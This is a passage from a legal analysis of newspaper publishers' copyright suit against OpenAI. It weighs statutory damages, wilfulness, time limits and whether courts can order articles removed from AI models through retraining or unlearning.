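These totals assume that each article is a separate violation. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a Pennsylvania judge decided that sending one photograph to many subscribers without its CMI was a single violation. OpenAI could similarly argue that it committed one violation by running one program over a dataset. The comparison is imperfect because the Associated Press distributed one work many times, whereas OpenAI allegedly removed CMI from many works.

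OpenAI could also challenge a huge award as unconstitutional. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said a statutory penalty is unlawful if wholly out of proportion to the offence. The publishers would have trouble defending $500 million under that test, because they have not identified any loss that the removal alone caused.

### What does the Anthropic settlement suggest?

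Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The amount per book was four times the minimum for infringement and 2 percent of the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement covered only books registered within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. The second condition closely follows section 412.

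The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to the price of news. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) notes that it arose from claims that Anthropic had downloaded pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. The book authors suing OpenAI have similar piracy claims, which Judge Sidney Stein refused to strike in October 2025. The newspaper publishers' closest allegation is that crawlers copied articles from behind paywalls.

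Articles are also much shorter than books. At $3,000 each, 9,500 articles would bring the registration publishers $28.5 million. But $3,000 for a 100,000-word book is 3 cents a word. At that rate, a 600-word article would earn $18, and all 9,500 would earn $171,000.

### Was the infringement wilful?

A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum for infringement fivefold but leave the minimum at $750. To prove wilfulness under the test that Wood applied in the album case, the publishers have to show that the defendants knew they were infringing or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Showing that OpenAI knew newspaper articles were under copyright is not enough, because it could have believed that training on them was fair use.

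That limits the value of the publishers' most prominent evidence, the "impossible" statement in OpenAI's written submission to the House of Lords, which they wrongly present as testimony by Sam Altman. In the same document, dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI said it believed copyright law does not forbid training. The document is also weak evidence of what OpenAI thought when it built WebText, because OpenAI wrote it more than four years later.

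The publishers also cite a dispute between Altman and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member. Toner had co-written a paper in October 2023 that mentioned copyright among the issues OpenAI had been criticized for. The paper shows that a board member knew about the criticism, but not that OpenAI agreed with it.

Two other facts are more useful to the publishers:

- They say every page that the companies copied carried a copyright notice and a link to terms of use. That should make it hard for OpenAI to claim innocent infringement, which can reduce the minimum to $200 per work.
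- News organizations have been suing OpenAI since 2023. Any later copying took place after the company knew that major newspapers considered it illegal.

But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and the two California fair use rulings of June 2025 and the federal government's support for OpenAI make it harder to call recent training reckless. Both came too late to explain what OpenAI believed in 2019.

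In its response to a US Patent and Trademark Office consultation that began in late 2019, OpenAI argued that training AI was fair use but acknowledged that the law was uncertain. A jury could treat this as evidence of good faith, or as proof that OpenAI knew the risk and went ahead.

Private records might reveal more. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and authors portions of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI's communications with its lawyers could also become evidence, because under *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991) a defendant that claims it believed its conduct was lawful may have to disclose the legal advice it received.

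The publishers will find it hard to prove that ordinary training was wilful infringement while judges still disagree about whether it is fair use. They would have a better chance if they found that someone at OpenAI had deliberately bypassed a newspaper's paywall.

The infringer's state of mind also affects the amount within each range. Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law* quotes a 1992 New York appeals ruling that lets a court consider it along with the infringer's savings and profits and the owner's lost revenue. In the album case, sales of less than $600 helped keep the award small. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month would support a larger award, though very little of it comes from these newspapers.

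A jury can still choose the maximum. In 2013 a Manhattan jury awarded the photographer Daniel Morel $1.2 million, or $150,000 for each of eight photographs of the Haiti earthquake, because Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had wilfully infringed his copyrights.

### Did the publishers sue too late?

A copyright owner must sue within three years after a claim "accrued". The publishers sued on 24 June 2026, so they can challenge anything the companies did in the previous three years. For earlier acts, including the creation of WebText and the training data for GPT-3, they need the discovery rule, under which a claim accrues when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The three-year limit also applies to CMI claims.

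Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Copyright Damages Have No Time Limit* says that at least 11 federal circuits recognize the discovery rule. The circuit that covers New York is one of them. Under the alternative rule, the time limit for suing starts to run when the infringement happens, whether or not the owner knows about it.

In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that an owner with a timely claim under the discovery rule can recover damages for the whole period of infringement, according to Justia's *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024). Sherman Nealy sued in 2018 over conduct going back to 2008, and said he had learned in 2016 that a music company was infringing his rights. The ruling overturned the New York appeals court's practice of limiting damages to the three years before a suit.

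But the Court only assumed that the discovery rule applied. Mintz's *Three Is (Not) A Magic Number* (2024) points out that this left open whether the Copyright Act allows the rule. If the Supreme Court rejected the rule, the publishers would lose their claims over the 2019 and 2020 datasets.

#### What Judge Stein has decided

OpenAI argued that the time limit barred claims by *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* group, but Stein rejected the argument in April 2025. The time limit is a defence that OpenAI has to prove, so the newspapers needed to show only that their claims might be timely. The question was whether *The New York Times* should have discovered the copying by 27 December 2020, and the *Daily News* group by 30 April 2021.

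OpenAI pointed to a May 2020 article on Microsoft's website about training AI on billions of public web pages. It also cited a *New York Times* story from that November, which said OpenAI had analysed nearly a trillion words from the internet. Stein found that neither article would have alerted the newspapers to the copying of their own work. He wrote in the Southern District of New York opinion that copyright owners have no general duty to "police the internet" and that large publishers do not face a stricter rule than small ones.

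Stein left OpenAI free to raise the issue again with evidence from discovery. OpenAI's September brief against the news plaintiffs has no section on time limits.

#### Why June 2023 is a harder date

Stein noted that OpenAI became a household name when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. That was after both of the dates he was considering, but seven months before the local publishers' cut-off. Much more was public by then:

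| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's description of WebText and of the programs it used to extract text; OpenWebText, the public imitation |
| May 2020 | OpenAI's list of the datasets used to train GPT-3 |
| 2021 | The study of C4 that the publishers now cite |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | A Bloomberg report on news companies' objections to OpenAI training on their articles |
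| April 2023 | A *Washington Post* tool that let anyone look up a website's share of C4 |
| 24 June 2023 | The cut-off for the local publishers |

The *Washington Post* tool is the most awkward item for the publishers, because two months before the cut-off any of them could have typed in its own site's address and seen the same kind of evidence their consultant later produced. They also describe finding their articles in Common Crawl as "a straightforward analysis", which raises the question of why nobody did it sooner.

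The publishers say that OpenAI's secrecy made it "impossible" to find out whether the company had used their work. They say they learned of the use only "years later", but do not say when.

The publishers still have a reasonable answer. The owner of the *Mountain Home News* could know that OpenAI had trained on the web in general without knowing that it had copied the paper's articles. C4 was Google's dataset, so the *Post*'s tool did not show what OpenAI had. New York law also requires OpenAI to identify facts that should have prompted each publisher to investigate, and the mere ability to run a search is not enough.

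Stein will therefore probably not dismiss the older claims at the start of the case. OpenAI could have a better chance of defeating them after discovery, for instance if it finds an email from early 2023 in which a newspaper executive worried about ChatGPT copying the paper's archive. How far back the claims can reach could differ for each of the 35 publishers.

If OpenAI won on this point, the publishers could still sue over copying since June 2023, because each new infringement starts its own three-year period. That would include recent retrieval, and the training of GPT-5.5 if OpenAI used their articles for it. But the publishers have the least evidence about recent models, and they would have to show that OpenAI again copied the articles or removed their CMI.

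### Can a court have articles removed from a model?

The publishers want the court to order the removal of registered works from OpenAI's models and training sets. They rely on section 503(b), which lets a judge order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies after a final judgment. *The New York Times* went further in its 2023 complaint and asked for the destruction of every model and training set that incorporated its work.

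Deleting an article from a training set is simple if OpenAI can find it. Removing it from a model is much harder, because its effect is spread across parameters that the model also uses for everything else. OpenAI would have three main options:

1. It could train a new model without the articles. This is the only sure method, but training a leading model costs a great deal. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.
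2. It could try "unlearning", which is further training meant to make the model forget particular text.
3. It could filter the model's answers. This would stop users from seeing the text but leave any memorized copy in place.

Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried the second method in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They trained a small Meta model to replace details from the Harry Potter novels with generic ones, and reported that it largely lost the ability to discuss the novels. Other researchers later recovered some of the supposedly removed knowledge in tests.

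Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books in *MUSE* (2024). Most of the methods reduced verbatim copying, but they often made the model worse at other tasks and struggled with large or repeated removals. They might therefore be feasible for removing a few hundred memorized articles, but removing every publisher's work would be much harder.

No reported American decision has ordered a company to destroy a large language model for copyright infringement. The Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete AI models, but in settlements under consumer protection law. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models built with users' pictures. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files but not its models.

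The publishers would first need to prove that a model has memorized their work. Their best evidence is for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are also the least useful targets. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3 from its products, and a court could not recall every copy of GPT-2 because OpenAI released it for anyone to download.

A publisher that wins has no automatic right to an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a judge has to consider whether money would be enough, how an injunction would affect each side, and the public interest. The United States (2026) has told Stein that restricting the development of language models would hinder scientific progress and American prosperity. It made that argument about fair use, but OpenAI could also use it to oppose an injunction.

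The New York Times, which is seeking to have OpenAI's models destroyed, was a defendant in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). The Supreme Court ruled in that case that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases, but said a court did not have to order the articles' removal and could consider a system of payment instead.

Delay could count against the publishers as well. The Supreme Court said in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014) that in extraordinary circumstances, waiting to sue can rule out a drastic remedy even if the claim is filed on time. Its example was a copyright owner who wanted a housing development torn down after people had moved in. OpenAI could argue that businesses and hundreds of millions of users now depend on its models.

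An order about retrieval would be easier to carry out, because OpenAI and Microsoft could stop fetching pages from particular websites without retraining their models. It might also protect articles the newspapers had not yet written. *Pacific & Southern v. Duncan* (1984) concerned a company that taped a television station's news and sold the clips. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that an injunction could cover the station's future, unregistered broadcasts. For a daily newspaper, that protection could be worth more than removing old articles from a model. But the five registration publishers would first have to win on retrieval.
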